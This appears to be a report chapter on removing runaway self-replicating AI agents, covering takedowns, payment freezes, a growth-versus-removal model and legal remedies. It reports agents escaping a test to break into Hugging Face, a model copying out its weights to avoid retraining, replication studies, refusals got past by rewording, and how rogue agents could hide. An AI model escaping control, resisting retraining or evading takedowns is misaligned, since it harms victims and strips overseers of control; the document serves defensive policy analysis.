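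A takedown usually begins with a report from a victim or a security company. The report must give the IP addresses the attack came from and the exact times, because cloud companies often reassign an address soon after a customer gives it up. Public registries record which organisation holds each block of addresses and where to send complaints about abuse.

The provider then matches the address and time to a customer. That customer may be innocent, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an application that somebody else had left open. Investigators may have to repeat this step for several relays, each with records held by a different company.

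Next the provider decides whether to act. Most hosting companies' terms let them suspend a customer for attacking others, so a convincing report may be enough. Investigators generally need a court order if the company refuses or if they want the customer's name and files. Some hosts, known as "bulletproof" hosts, attract customers by ignoring complaints, and a court in another country may have no power over them.

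Suspension is technically simple, since the provider only has to stop the machine or disconnect it. A careful provider also keeps a copy of the machine's disk, and of its memory if possible. The disk and memory might hold the AI's weights and instructions, stolen passwords and a list of the AI's other copies. If the provider deletes the machine without saving this data, investigators lose their best lead to those other copies.

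The last step is to redirect traffic. Programs on hijacked machines often contact a central server for orders. If the police take over that server, or get its domain name pointed at a server of their own, the programs connect to a server the police control. Each connection reveals the hijacked machine's address, and if the program accepts orders from that server, the police may be able to order it to remove itself.

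### QakBot and Emotet

QakBot was a criminal program that spread through spam email and formed a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that its operators used mostly to install other harmful software on those machines. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, the FBI got into QakBot's systems and identified more than 700,000 computers that appeared to be infected, over 200,000 of them in the United States. The FBI redirected the botnet's traffic through its own servers and used them to send the infected computers a command to download a file that uninstalled QakBot.

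The takedown began on August 25, 2023, according to Krebs on Security (2023), and the authorities announced it four days later. The visible part of a takedown can therefore be very quick, although this one depended on an investigation that had already found a way in. Authorities in seven countries took part, and several companies and non-profit groups helped warn victims. The police recovered more than 6.5 million stolen passwords and other credentials.

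The uninstaller removed QakBot but no other harmful software. The authorities seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the operators had received fees connected with about $58 million in ransoms between October 2021 and April 2023. The operation also left the people behind QakBot free. Microsoft saw a new QakBot email campaign begin on December 11, 2023, about fifteen weeks after the operation was announced. When American prosecutors charged the alleged leader in May 2025, they said the group had continued to attack companies by other methods.

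Emotet, a similar botnet, was interrupted for longer, about ten months. In January 2021, police from eight countries took control of several hundred of its servers and redirected the infected machines to police servers. American prosecutors counted more than 1.6 million infected computers over the preceding months. The police sent out an update that removed Emotet on April 25, and the delay of nearly three months gave investigators and victims time to look for other damage. Emotet returned that November with help from another criminal botnet.

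Both operations freed very large numbers of computers and interrupted the criminals' business for months. Neither stopped the criminals permanently, because people who knew how to build the botnet were still at large and could rent new servers.

A population of runaway AIs would probably be harder to remove by this method. The computers QakBot infected took commands from a central server, so whoever controlled the server controlled the botnet. A copy of an AI that carries its own weights can decide for itself what to do next and may never contact a central server. Each copy might also know how to rebuild the whole network, which only the human operators knew how to do in QakBot's case.

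Copies that work together would still need somewhere to exchange messages, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Whoever runs that service could close it, or leave it open and let investigators read the messages and trace the senders. Copies that avoided all contact would be harder to find this way, but they would have to repeat one another's work.

### Recognising an AI customer or visitor

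Suppliers would need fewer takedowns if they could recognise dangerous customers before serving them. Several ways to do this are in use in 2026, but none covers most of the internet.

Cloud companies can check their customers' identities, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. A customer might have to show an identity document and take a photograph of their face, or prove that a company exists. In practice, large providers usually want a working payment card and a telephone number, while in 2024 some smaller ones would rent out several machines with eight H100s each without asking for identification. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, but this would not bind providers in countries without a similar rule.

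Identity checks stopped AI models in early tests. In *RepliBench* (2025), Britain's AI Security Institute asked models to fool a simple check by producing a false identity document and a matching face, and they failed completely. The institute expected this to change as image generation improved, so checks based on uploaded pictures are probably much weaker now. An agent could also pay a person to open the account or set up a company as a front. The check would then identify a human, whom investigators could question.

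An agent identifier is a label that identifies which agent is acting, who operates it and perhaps where to complain. Businesses already use these internally. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, for example, gives an agent its own entry in a company's directory, so that administrators can see what it may do and withdraw its permissions. The open internet has no general register of agents. If it did, a victim could look up the operator from an entry in its logs instead of tracing the agent back through addresses and relays.

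A plain label is easy to forge, so some agents now sign their web requests. The agent's software sends a digital signature with each request, covering details such as the site it is visiting and the time. The site checks the signature against a public key that the agent's operator has published at a known address. A copied signature soon expires and doesn't work on other sites. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests since 2025, and Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, checks such signatures for its customers.

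Signed requests let a site admit agents from operators it trusts and block operators that misbehave. They do not expose a rogue agent, which can omit the signature and imitate an ordinary browser. Ordinary browsers do not sign their requests, so a site that blocked every unsigned request would block nearly all its human visitors.

Proof of personhood is a credential showing that its holder is a real and distinct person, ideally without showing which person. World (formerly Worldcoin) issues one after scanning a person's irises, and millions of people have it. Few services require it, and several governments have restricted the scanning over privacy concerns. A person can also sell or lend the credential to an agent. Even so, an agent that wanted 10,000 accounts would have to find 10,000 people willing to do that, which is a real obstacle to growth.

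Suppliers can also block payments. Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest dollar-based digital currencies, can freeze the holdings at an address by adding it to a blocked list, which stops the currency's software from moving the money. Both companies do this when the police ask, and an American law passed in 2025 requires such issuers to be able to. Bitcoin has no issuer, so nobody can freeze it in this way. The police have to obtain the secret keys that control it or wait until the owner moves it to an exchange that will cooperate.

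Freezing money works only if it happens before the money is moved. The public record of transfers helps because anyone can use it to follow payments between addresses, though it doesn't name their owners. The sums matter for agents that pay for their own computing. At the prices above, the $8.6 million taken from QakBot would have paid for roughly 490 to 980 copies of a small model for a year. Losing money might hardly slow a copy running on a stolen machine, since it pays no rent.

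### Whether capable agents could stay hidden

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR considered what would happen if AI agents tried to evade these measures. It argued that capable agents could earn money, acquire chips and spread across hidden clusters, and that authorities would find it impractical to shut down all the clusters. METR's researchers disagreed about how large the population of these agents would become.

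The argument for expecting hidden clusters to survive is that many chips are already in circulation and few of them are tracked. Agents could rent machines from providers that don't vet their customers, or use people and front companies to buy gaming graphics cards in shops. Some data centres will host a customer's machines without checking closely what they are used for, and a small cluster could run in an ordinary office. If the agents split into hundreds of separate cells, each with its own accounts and security, discovering one would reveal little about the others. None of this requires superhuman ability, since criminal and insurgent networks have survived for years under heavy pressure using much the same methods.

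AI agents may struggle to operate at a large scale, because a larger population does more that somebody might notice and needs more chips, which are easier to control than fraud. Once sellers and governments saw the danger, they could handle new chips more carefully, and the agents would fall further behind legitimate laboratories as their old hardware aged.

Both positions can be right, because a population can be impossible to eliminate and still be small. The harm a small population could do depends on how capable its agents are. A thousand copies of a mediocre model might be a persistent fraud problem, but the same number of copies would be much worse if the model were one that finds new software flaws.

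The evidence on whether AI systems could replicate has changed a great deal since 2024. RepliBench divides replication into obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy, and keeping it running. In the first results, the best model had more than a 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of 20 task groups. Models were good at renting machines and moving cryptocurrency but poor at setting up copies that would last.

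The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of RepliBench's 20 tests, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by the summer of 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed at replicating themselves in real conditions. RepliBench tests each part of the task separately, so a model that fails an essential part probably can't replicate, but one that passes every part might still fail to combine them.

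Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, has since shown models doing the whole sequence. In the study, by Air and colleagues, they broke into another machine, copied a working AI onto it and started it. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. These closed models could not reach their own weights, so they installed an open-weight model called Qwen. One small version of Qwen, which needs only a single A100 GPU, copied itself in 33% of attempts, the same rate as GPT-5.4.

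All these rates exclude attempts that the model refused, and GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. Refusals offer limited protection because rewording the request often got past them, and anyone who holds the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

The copies could also make further copies. In one run, the small Qwen model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. Later copies in a chain succeeded less often. For a larger version of Qwen, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third.

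Critics think the test is a poor guide to real networks. In *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Landymore quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, who compared such test environments to "soft jelly". The researchers had planted the weaknesses themselves, and O'Reilly expected the results to be far less frightening on a network with even moderate monitoring. O'Reilly added that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for each new victim would be very conspicuous. The experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks than about an AI acting alone.

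The first objection is sound, and Air and colleagues largely accept it. The machines had an exploitable flaw and no defences, and the agents were told where to find them. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding servers reachable from the internet with suitable chips and a weakness the model can exploit.

The point about file size is weaker than it looks, because companies that work with AI, which are also the ones with the right chips, routinely move files this large. In some runs the agent told the new machine to download the weights from Hugging Face instead of sending them itself, though no one had suggested this. The download looks like ordinary traffic to the victim, but it gives Hugging Face a chance to refuse.

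Later work has reduced the hardware obstacle. *New AI Cyber Worm Thinks Up Its Own Attacks To Infect Computers* (Harper, June 2026) describes a worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine, built on an open model that ran on one graphics processor. The worm adapted its attacks to the networks it encountered. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) reports that the makers of such a prototype hope it will help the world prepare.

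In October, Anthropic published research in which a program divided itself among 15 Android television boxes and used a little of each one's power. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks AI worms are months away and that small connected devices are especially exposed because their owners seldom update them. If a useful model can run this way, it has an enormous number of possible hosts, most of them without security staff. A model spread over television boxes would probably be slow, though, and might stop working whenever enough boxes were switched off.

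A model also has to attempt replication, either on its own or because somebody who controls it tells it to. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training that led it to expect retraining for harmful purposes. Without that training, it tried in 0.5% of trials. The AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests. Criminals are the more immediate concern, since they can instruct an agent to spread.

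Developers have made replication less of a barrier to release. Anthropic's safety policy once listed it among the abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version dropped it. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay a release.

AIs may soon be able to run on networks with no supplier that could be asked to cut them off. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes Moltbunker, a project that promises agents a decentralised network where they can copy themselves "without centralized gatekeepers". The post says that Moltbunker is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but that a working equivalent could plausibly appear within a year.

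### Growth against removal

A simple model shows what takedowns would have to achieve. It is an illustration, and its numbers are not a forecast. Suppose that each copy of an AI makes new copies at an average rate of *g* per day, and that suppliers and defenders remove a fraction *t* of all copies per day. Starting from *N*₀ copies, the number after *d* days is

*N* = *N*₀ e^((*g* − *t*)*d*)

The population shrinks only if the removal rate, *t*, is greater than the growth rate, *g*. If the copies would double every five days with no removals, *g* is ln 2 / 5, or about 0.139 per day. At a constant removal rate, the average copy lasts 1/*t* days, so the population shrinks only if that average is less than 1/0.139, or about 7.2 days.

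Present-day defenders might not manage that. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If half of all copies survived for 10 days, *t* would be about 0.069, and copies that would otherwise double every five days would still double every ten. The 10-day median comes mostly from attacks by people, and a conspicuous AI might be caught sooner, but defenders would still have to remove each copy after detecting it.

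The growth rate is much less certain. Air and colleagues measured 30 to 60 minutes for each copy, but they supplied a vulnerable machine. On the internet, a copy would spend most of its time looking for one. If each copy made one serious attempt a day and 6% of attempts worked, *g* would be only 0.06, and the population would shrink as long as the average copy lasted less than about 17 days. A removal effort that fails in the first case would succeed in this one. The outcome depends heavily on how often an AI can find suitable machines on the internet, which nobody has measured.

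Copies of the AI have to be removed steadily, because the population can recover from a single large takedown. If the police removed 99% of the copies in a day and then stopped, a population that doubled every five days would recover in 33 days. The number of staff at providers limits how fast copies can be removed. If providers could remove at most 50 copies a day, the population would keep growing once it exceeded about 360 copies, each making 0.139 new ones per day. Defenders therefore gain most by acting early and by using methods that remove many copies at once, such as fixing a flaw that all of them rely on.

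The model so far assumes that somebody can remove every copy. Some hosts would be out of reach, such as a bulletproof provider, a machine in a country whose government refuses to help, or a computer whose owner wants the AI to keep running. Suppose a fixed share of new copies land on such hosts, where nobody ever removes them, and go on making copies at the same rate as before. With *g* still at 0.139, the population would eventually behave as follows:

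| Average life of a copy within reach | Every host within reach | 1 in 100 new copies out of reach | 1 in 10 new copies out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | Doubles every 18 days | Doubles every 17 days | Doubles every 11 days |
| 5 days | Halves every 11 days | Doubles every 164 days | Doubles every 23 days |
| 2 days | Halves every 2 days | Doubles every 363 days | Doubles every 38 days |
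| 1 day | Halves every 19 hours | Doubles every 431 days | Doubles every 44 days |

If defenders can't reach some share of the hosts, however small, faster takedowns elsewhere can slow the growth in copies but cannot reverse it. Even if defenders instantly removed every copy they could reach, the number of remaining copies would double every 50 days if one new copy in ten landed on an unreachable host, and every 500 days if one in a hundred did. Doubling every 500 days would leave time for other measures.

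Safe hosts would eventually run out. Suppose they had room for only 100 copies, and copies everywhere else lasted five days on average. The protected copies would keep sending out replacements, and the number of unprotected copies would settle at about 226. Suppliers could hold it there as long as they kept removing copies at the same rate, and could lower it by removing them faster or by making new machines harder to rent or break into. To end the outbreak, somebody would have to stop the 100 protected copies by pressuring their hosts or cutting those hosts off from the network.

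## Using the law against the people and companies behind an AI

An AI's host, developer or operator that ignores complaints may still obey a court. No legal system treats an AI as a person that a victim can sue or a state can punish, so the law acts on the people and companies with inside access. A court or regulator can order them to use that access, for example to switch a model off, or to share it so that an outside party can read a company's records or test an unreleased model.

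The main legal instruments differ in who may use them and how long they take:

| Instrument | Who may use it | How fast it works | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A customer, against its supplier | At once if the customer simply leaves; months or years in court | Whatever the supplier promised, such as logs or an audit |
| Inspection and recall | A regulator | Weeks to months | Documents, access to a model, repairs, withdrawal from sale |
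| Incident reporting | A government agency | One to 15 days after discovery | A report |
| Injunction | A victim, or a state's attorney general | Days in an emergency, otherwise months | An action, or an end to one |
| Court disclosure | Either side in a lawsuit | Often a year or more | Internal documents, logs and data |
| Damages | Injured people and companies | Usually years | Money |
| Criminal law | Police and prosecutors | Days for a search warrant, years for a conviction | Evidence, seizure, fines, prison |

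### Contracts

A customer that rents a model has the fastest remedy, because it can stop using the service as soon as it loses confidence. A good contract also lets the customer sue if the provider breaks certain promises, such as to announce changes to the model in advance, keep logs for a set period, report security incidents within days and admit an auditor. But the customer has to obtain these promises before signing. A small business that accepts a large provider's standard terms will probably get few of them, and the terms will probably cap what the provider must pay if something goes wrong.

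A contract binds only the parties to it, so most victims of somebody else's agent have no contract to rely on. Hugging Face may be an exception, since OpenAI was one of its customers. If OpenAI had accepted terms that forbid break-ins, Hugging Face could argue that the intrusion by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 breached those terms.

### Inspection and recall in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission inspect general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and take them off the market. The Commission's AI Office does this work, requesting documents and information under Article 91 and evaluating the models themselves under Article 92. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent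 experts to evaluate the model, who can then gain access that ordinary customers don't have.

The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The EU AI Act calls these "requests", but a provider can be fined for refusing one. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A provider can be fined just for refusing to answer a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

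These powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains that an amending law postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027. The amendment did not delay the powers over general-purpose models.

The Commission has used its formal powers cautiously so far. The AI Office prefers to begin with informal discussions and turns to formal powers if these are not enough. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said on September 11 that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By mid-October, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging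 Face, the Commission had not gone beyond asking questions.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), drawing on reporting by Euronews, says the requests concerned the Hugging Face intrusion and an Anthropic model that got into three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, argues that this exemption covers both incidents. A Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model escapes a test and affects the European market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

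The Commission has the better argument about the purpose of the exemption, which is to protect experiments that stay in the laboratory. But Scannell's reading fits the wording more easily, because an escape doesn't obviously amount to placing a model on the market. Even if the Commission wins, its strongest power, ordering a recall, may be of little use, because the main model in the July intrusion was unreleased and there was nothing to recall. An order to reduce the risk would be more useful, because it could require the developer to change how it runs its tests.

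A recall also cannot bring back an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Only the Commission can use these powers, but an outside party can prompt it to act through the complaint tool, the whistleblower tool or the channel for companies that build on other firms' models, all of which Mätzler describes.

### A draft American law

A draft American bill would require a court ruling before the government could block a model. Anthropic had been circulating the confidential draft in Congress before Politico published it in October 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would have to show a federal court a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack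 or a model's escape from its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Private evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. But they wouldn't need a licence, and critics expect them to compete by offering the easiest audits.

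The draft is narrower than what Anthropic proposed four months earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes a June framework under which governments could block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", even if the harm was not imminent. An Anthropic spokesperson nevertheless said the bill represents the June proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026). After the leak, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws.

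The case for involving a judge is reasonable. Anthropic has reason to want a check on officials after a government order led it to withdraw two models in June. But requiring imminent harm suits a visible emergency better than a danger that builds up unnoticed. The July intrusion would probably have failed the test, even though the agents had escaped their developer's control. They injured nobody, and the government would have struggled to prove that they were about to cause a billion dollars in damage.

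The European and American approaches also differ in whether the provider or the public bears the risk of delay. A provider that challenges a Commission decision in the EU's courts must normally obey the decision in the meantime, unless a judge suspends it. Under the American draft, the model would stay in use until the government won in court. A law could limit both risks by letting an agency suspend a model for a short period, such as two weeks, and requiring a court's approval for anything longer.

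### Incident reports

A developer may know that it has lost control of an AI before anyone outside the company does. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers. The law also protects whistleblowers, a provision highlighted by Anthropic, which endorsed the law before it passed. SB 53 doesn't let California inspect a model or take it out of use.

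Its definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls also counts, but only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July intrusion injured nobody, so it would have to qualify as deception. ExploitGym tested hacking ability, not deception, so the exception for tests probably wouldn't apply. OpenAI could still dispute whether the agents' behaviour showed a materially greater risk.

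The European rules have shorter deadlines for some events. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. OpenAI came forward within about a day of recognising the agents as its own, so a five-day deadline would not have helped Hugging Face. A duty to report containment failures might have helped, because OpenAI had its first warning about six weeks before the attack.

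Reports go to officials, who may not warn the people at risk. California exempts the reports it receives from public-records requests, and its public summaries will be annual and anonymised. SB 53 also lets members of the public, including victims, report incidents.

### Injunctions and court disclosure

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and a judge can fine or jail people who disobey. In an emergency, an American federal judge can issue a temporary order within a day without hearing the other side. This order normally lasts up to 14 days. To get a longer order while the case continues, the claimant must show that it is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair.

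A claimant can sue without knowing who the defendant is. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people who had used stolen keys to access its AI services and sell others a way around the safeguards. A court let Microsoft seize a website central to the scheme, and about two months later the company named several of the people involved. This approach works against a hidden operator that relies on domain names or servers within the court's jurisdiction.

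Claimants have also asked courts to restrict developers themselves. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, relying partly on consumer-protection law. On September 28 the state asked for a temporary injunction (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The injunction would stop OpenAI from developing models without outside guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). Florida made the request almost four months after suing, and judges often treat such a delay as a sign that a request isn't urgent, but OpenAI's disclosures over the summer gave the state a new reason to ask.

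The day after Florida's request, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the July intrusion. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The law already forbids such access, and the order would add the threat of contempt. Florida's request, if granted, would have a greater effect on safety because it would bring outsiders into the development process.

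LASST must first show that the intrusion harmed LASST itself. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief officials and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023, so the claim has some chance. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, says the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not.

Judges may be reluctant to decide how a company should develop AI. MLex, a legal news service, reports that a claimant named Hunt asked a court to bar OpenAI's products from Hawaii. OpenAI has answered a suit like this by arguing that such grievances are policy issues, which a court cannot resolve without weighing society's competing interests. That argument is strong against a request to ban a product statewide, but weaker against a request to stop one company from repeating a specific illegal act.

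A lawsuit can also give outsiders access to a company's internal records. If an American case survives its early stages, each side can require the other to produce relevant documents and data. In The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, filed in December 2023, the newspaper's lawyers searched OpenAI's training data on machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. That is deeper access than most auditors get, but the order came almost two years after the suit began. Courts also usually forbid lawyers from using such material outside the case, so a claimant who learns of a danger may be unable to warn the public.

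Agencies can often get documents sooner. On October 14, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents. The agency can ask a court to enforce these demands. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that members of a Senate subcommittee had already written to Altman about the intrusion. Such a letter does not legally require an answer.

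### Damages and the end of Character.AI

Damages compensate a victim after the harm, and they can also change how a company behaves if it expects future claims to cost more than prevention. Claims against Character.AI, which lets people talk to chatbots with invented personalities, show both this influence and its limits.

In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had killed himself after months of conversations with one of its chatbots. Other families brought similar cases. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the Florida case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle several of the families' cases.

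Meanwhile, Character.AI had stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company called these "extraordinary steps" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The families had no access to the model, but the company used its own access to make much the sort of change they wanted.

The suits probably contributed to that decision, but the company was also under other pressure. It announced the change in October 2025, a year after the first suit over a death. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into AI companions the month before, and senators had proposed banning them for minors the day before the announcement. The settlements, by contrast, resulted directly from the suits.

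Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It cited high costs and potential litigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The families' lawsuits alone don't explain the bankruptcy, because the company had already settled several of them and running chatbots for more than 20 million people a month is expensive.

During its bankruptcy, Character.AI proposed to sell its users' conversations, some of which were about self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the proposed sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The leading bidder was a company formed on November 13, one day before Character.AI chose it. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected that the deal would not require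 the buyer to follow the existing privacy policy or honour requests to delete data.

In December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. The service will continue and users' data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The attorneys general probably deserve much of the credit for that exception, since the deal they had objected to included minors' data. There is less reason to credit the families' suits, although they had drawn attention to the danger years earlier.

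None of this switched the model off. Bankruptcy can also weaken damages as a tool. An American bankruptcy filing pauses most private lawsuits against the company, and a court can let a buyer take the business free of many old claims. Families with unpaid claims then have to share what is left with other creditors. State regulators can generally keep enforcing safety laws during a bankruptcy, which is one reason their intervention mattered.

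### Liability for the July 2026 intrusion

Criminal law applies easily to a person who tells an agent to break into a company, because the agent is a tool and its user intended the crime. The law is harder to apply to the July intrusion because OpenAI told its agents to attack practice targets inside a closed test, but they attacked a real company outside it.

Schneier asked why prosecutors should treat this differently from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that got out of hand. In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that spread to about a tenth of the machines on the internet, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*. Morris had not meant to crash them, but a mistake made the program copy itself far too often. A court convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act,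 the main American law against hacking, and sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine.

In 1991 the appeals court rejected Morris's argument that prosecutors had to prove he intended the damage. The prosecutors had to prove only that he intended to access computers without authorisation, and he had written the worm to do that. OpenAI therefore could not escape liability simply by saying that it meant no harm. But it could say that it never intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's machines, whereas Morris could not say the same about his worm and the computers it entered.

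The present law keeps this distinction. Some of its offences require only recklessness about the damage, but prosecutors must still prove that the access was intentional. To show intent, they might cite the warnings OpenAI had before the attack. But OpenAI fixed the flaw it knew about and only then resumed testing, which looks more like carelessness, or perhaps recklessness, than a wish to let the agents out. On the public evidence, a conviction under this law seems unlikely.

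LASST's civil suit relies on a California computer-crime law that requires the defendant to have acted "knowingly". According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST argues that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. In the complaint, LASST also quotes METR's finding that some agents recognised their actions were "out of scope and unethical". Courts attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer, but it is far from settled that they would do the same with a program's knowledge.

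Another California law, in force since January 1, 2026, bars developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This helps victims because OpenAI cannot simply blame the agents, but LASST still has to prove what people at OpenAI knew.

A negligence claim might be easier for Hugging Face to win. Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused Hugging Face's losses, but not that OpenAI wanted or knew of the intrusion. OpenAI's records of earlier escapes would help show that the danger was foreseeable. Hugging Face's investigation and repair costs could count as losses, though American courts sometimes limit negligence claims for purely financial harm.

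Congress could also change the criminal law. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy to extend the hacking law to "AI agent operators". A new offence could punish developers who recklessly let agents escape. It should probably allow leniency for those who promptly report an escape, so that developers still come forward.

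### Striking back

A victim generally may not hack the attacker in return. Neither the American hacking law nor Britain's Computer Misuse Act has an exception for self-defence. A 2017 bill in Congress would have allowed some private counter-attacks, but neither it nor a later version became law.

The reasons against counter-attacking are practical as well as legal. Attackers often work through machines that belong to innocent people, as OpenAI's agents did with the Modal customer's application. A victim that disabled the machine might harm the customer without stopping the agents, which could move elsewhere. It might also destroy the logs needed to trace the developer. If the machine were abroad, a foreign government might treat the counter-attack as an attack by the victim's country.

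Whether a defence is lawful depends mainly on whose computer the defender touches. A company may block an agent, mislead it with decoys and post a message telling it to stop, because these actions happen on the company's own systems. The milder version of Mantis, which wastes an intruder's time, is probably lawful for the same reason, although no court has tested how much of a burden a defender may impose. The aggressive version would very likely break the law because it takes control of the attacker's machine.

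Whether it is legal to access a machine can depend on its owner's permission. Recovering the agents' logs from the hijacked application was ordinary cooperation if Modal's customer agreed to let Hugging Face do it, but it could count as unauthorised access if nobody with authority agreed, however useful the logs were.

With a warrant, the police can act on machines that belong to other people. In April 2021 the FBI obtained one to enter hundreds of privately owned servers and remove software that hackers had left there, without first asking the owners. A victim that needs action on somebody else's machine can ask the police to seek a warrant, ask a court for an injunction or ask the host to help. Each takes longer than hacking back, and none is certain to work within 46 hours, the time that AI agents spent inside Hugging Face.

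### Programs that nobody owns

So far there has been a person or company to sue, inspect or prosecute, but a runaway AI with no operator may have neither. American courts have already dealt with a program that nobody controls, called Tornado Cash. It is a group of smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically when someone uses them, on Ethereum, a public blockchain. They mix people's cryptocurrency to make it hard to trace. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up the power to change or remove the main contracts.

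In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, which North Korean hackers had used to launder stolen money. Six users challenged the decision. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had no power to block Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts. The sanctions law covers property in which a foreign person or country has an interest. The court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that owners can stop others from using what they own, but nobody could stop anyone from using these contracts. The court left any change in the law to Congress, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

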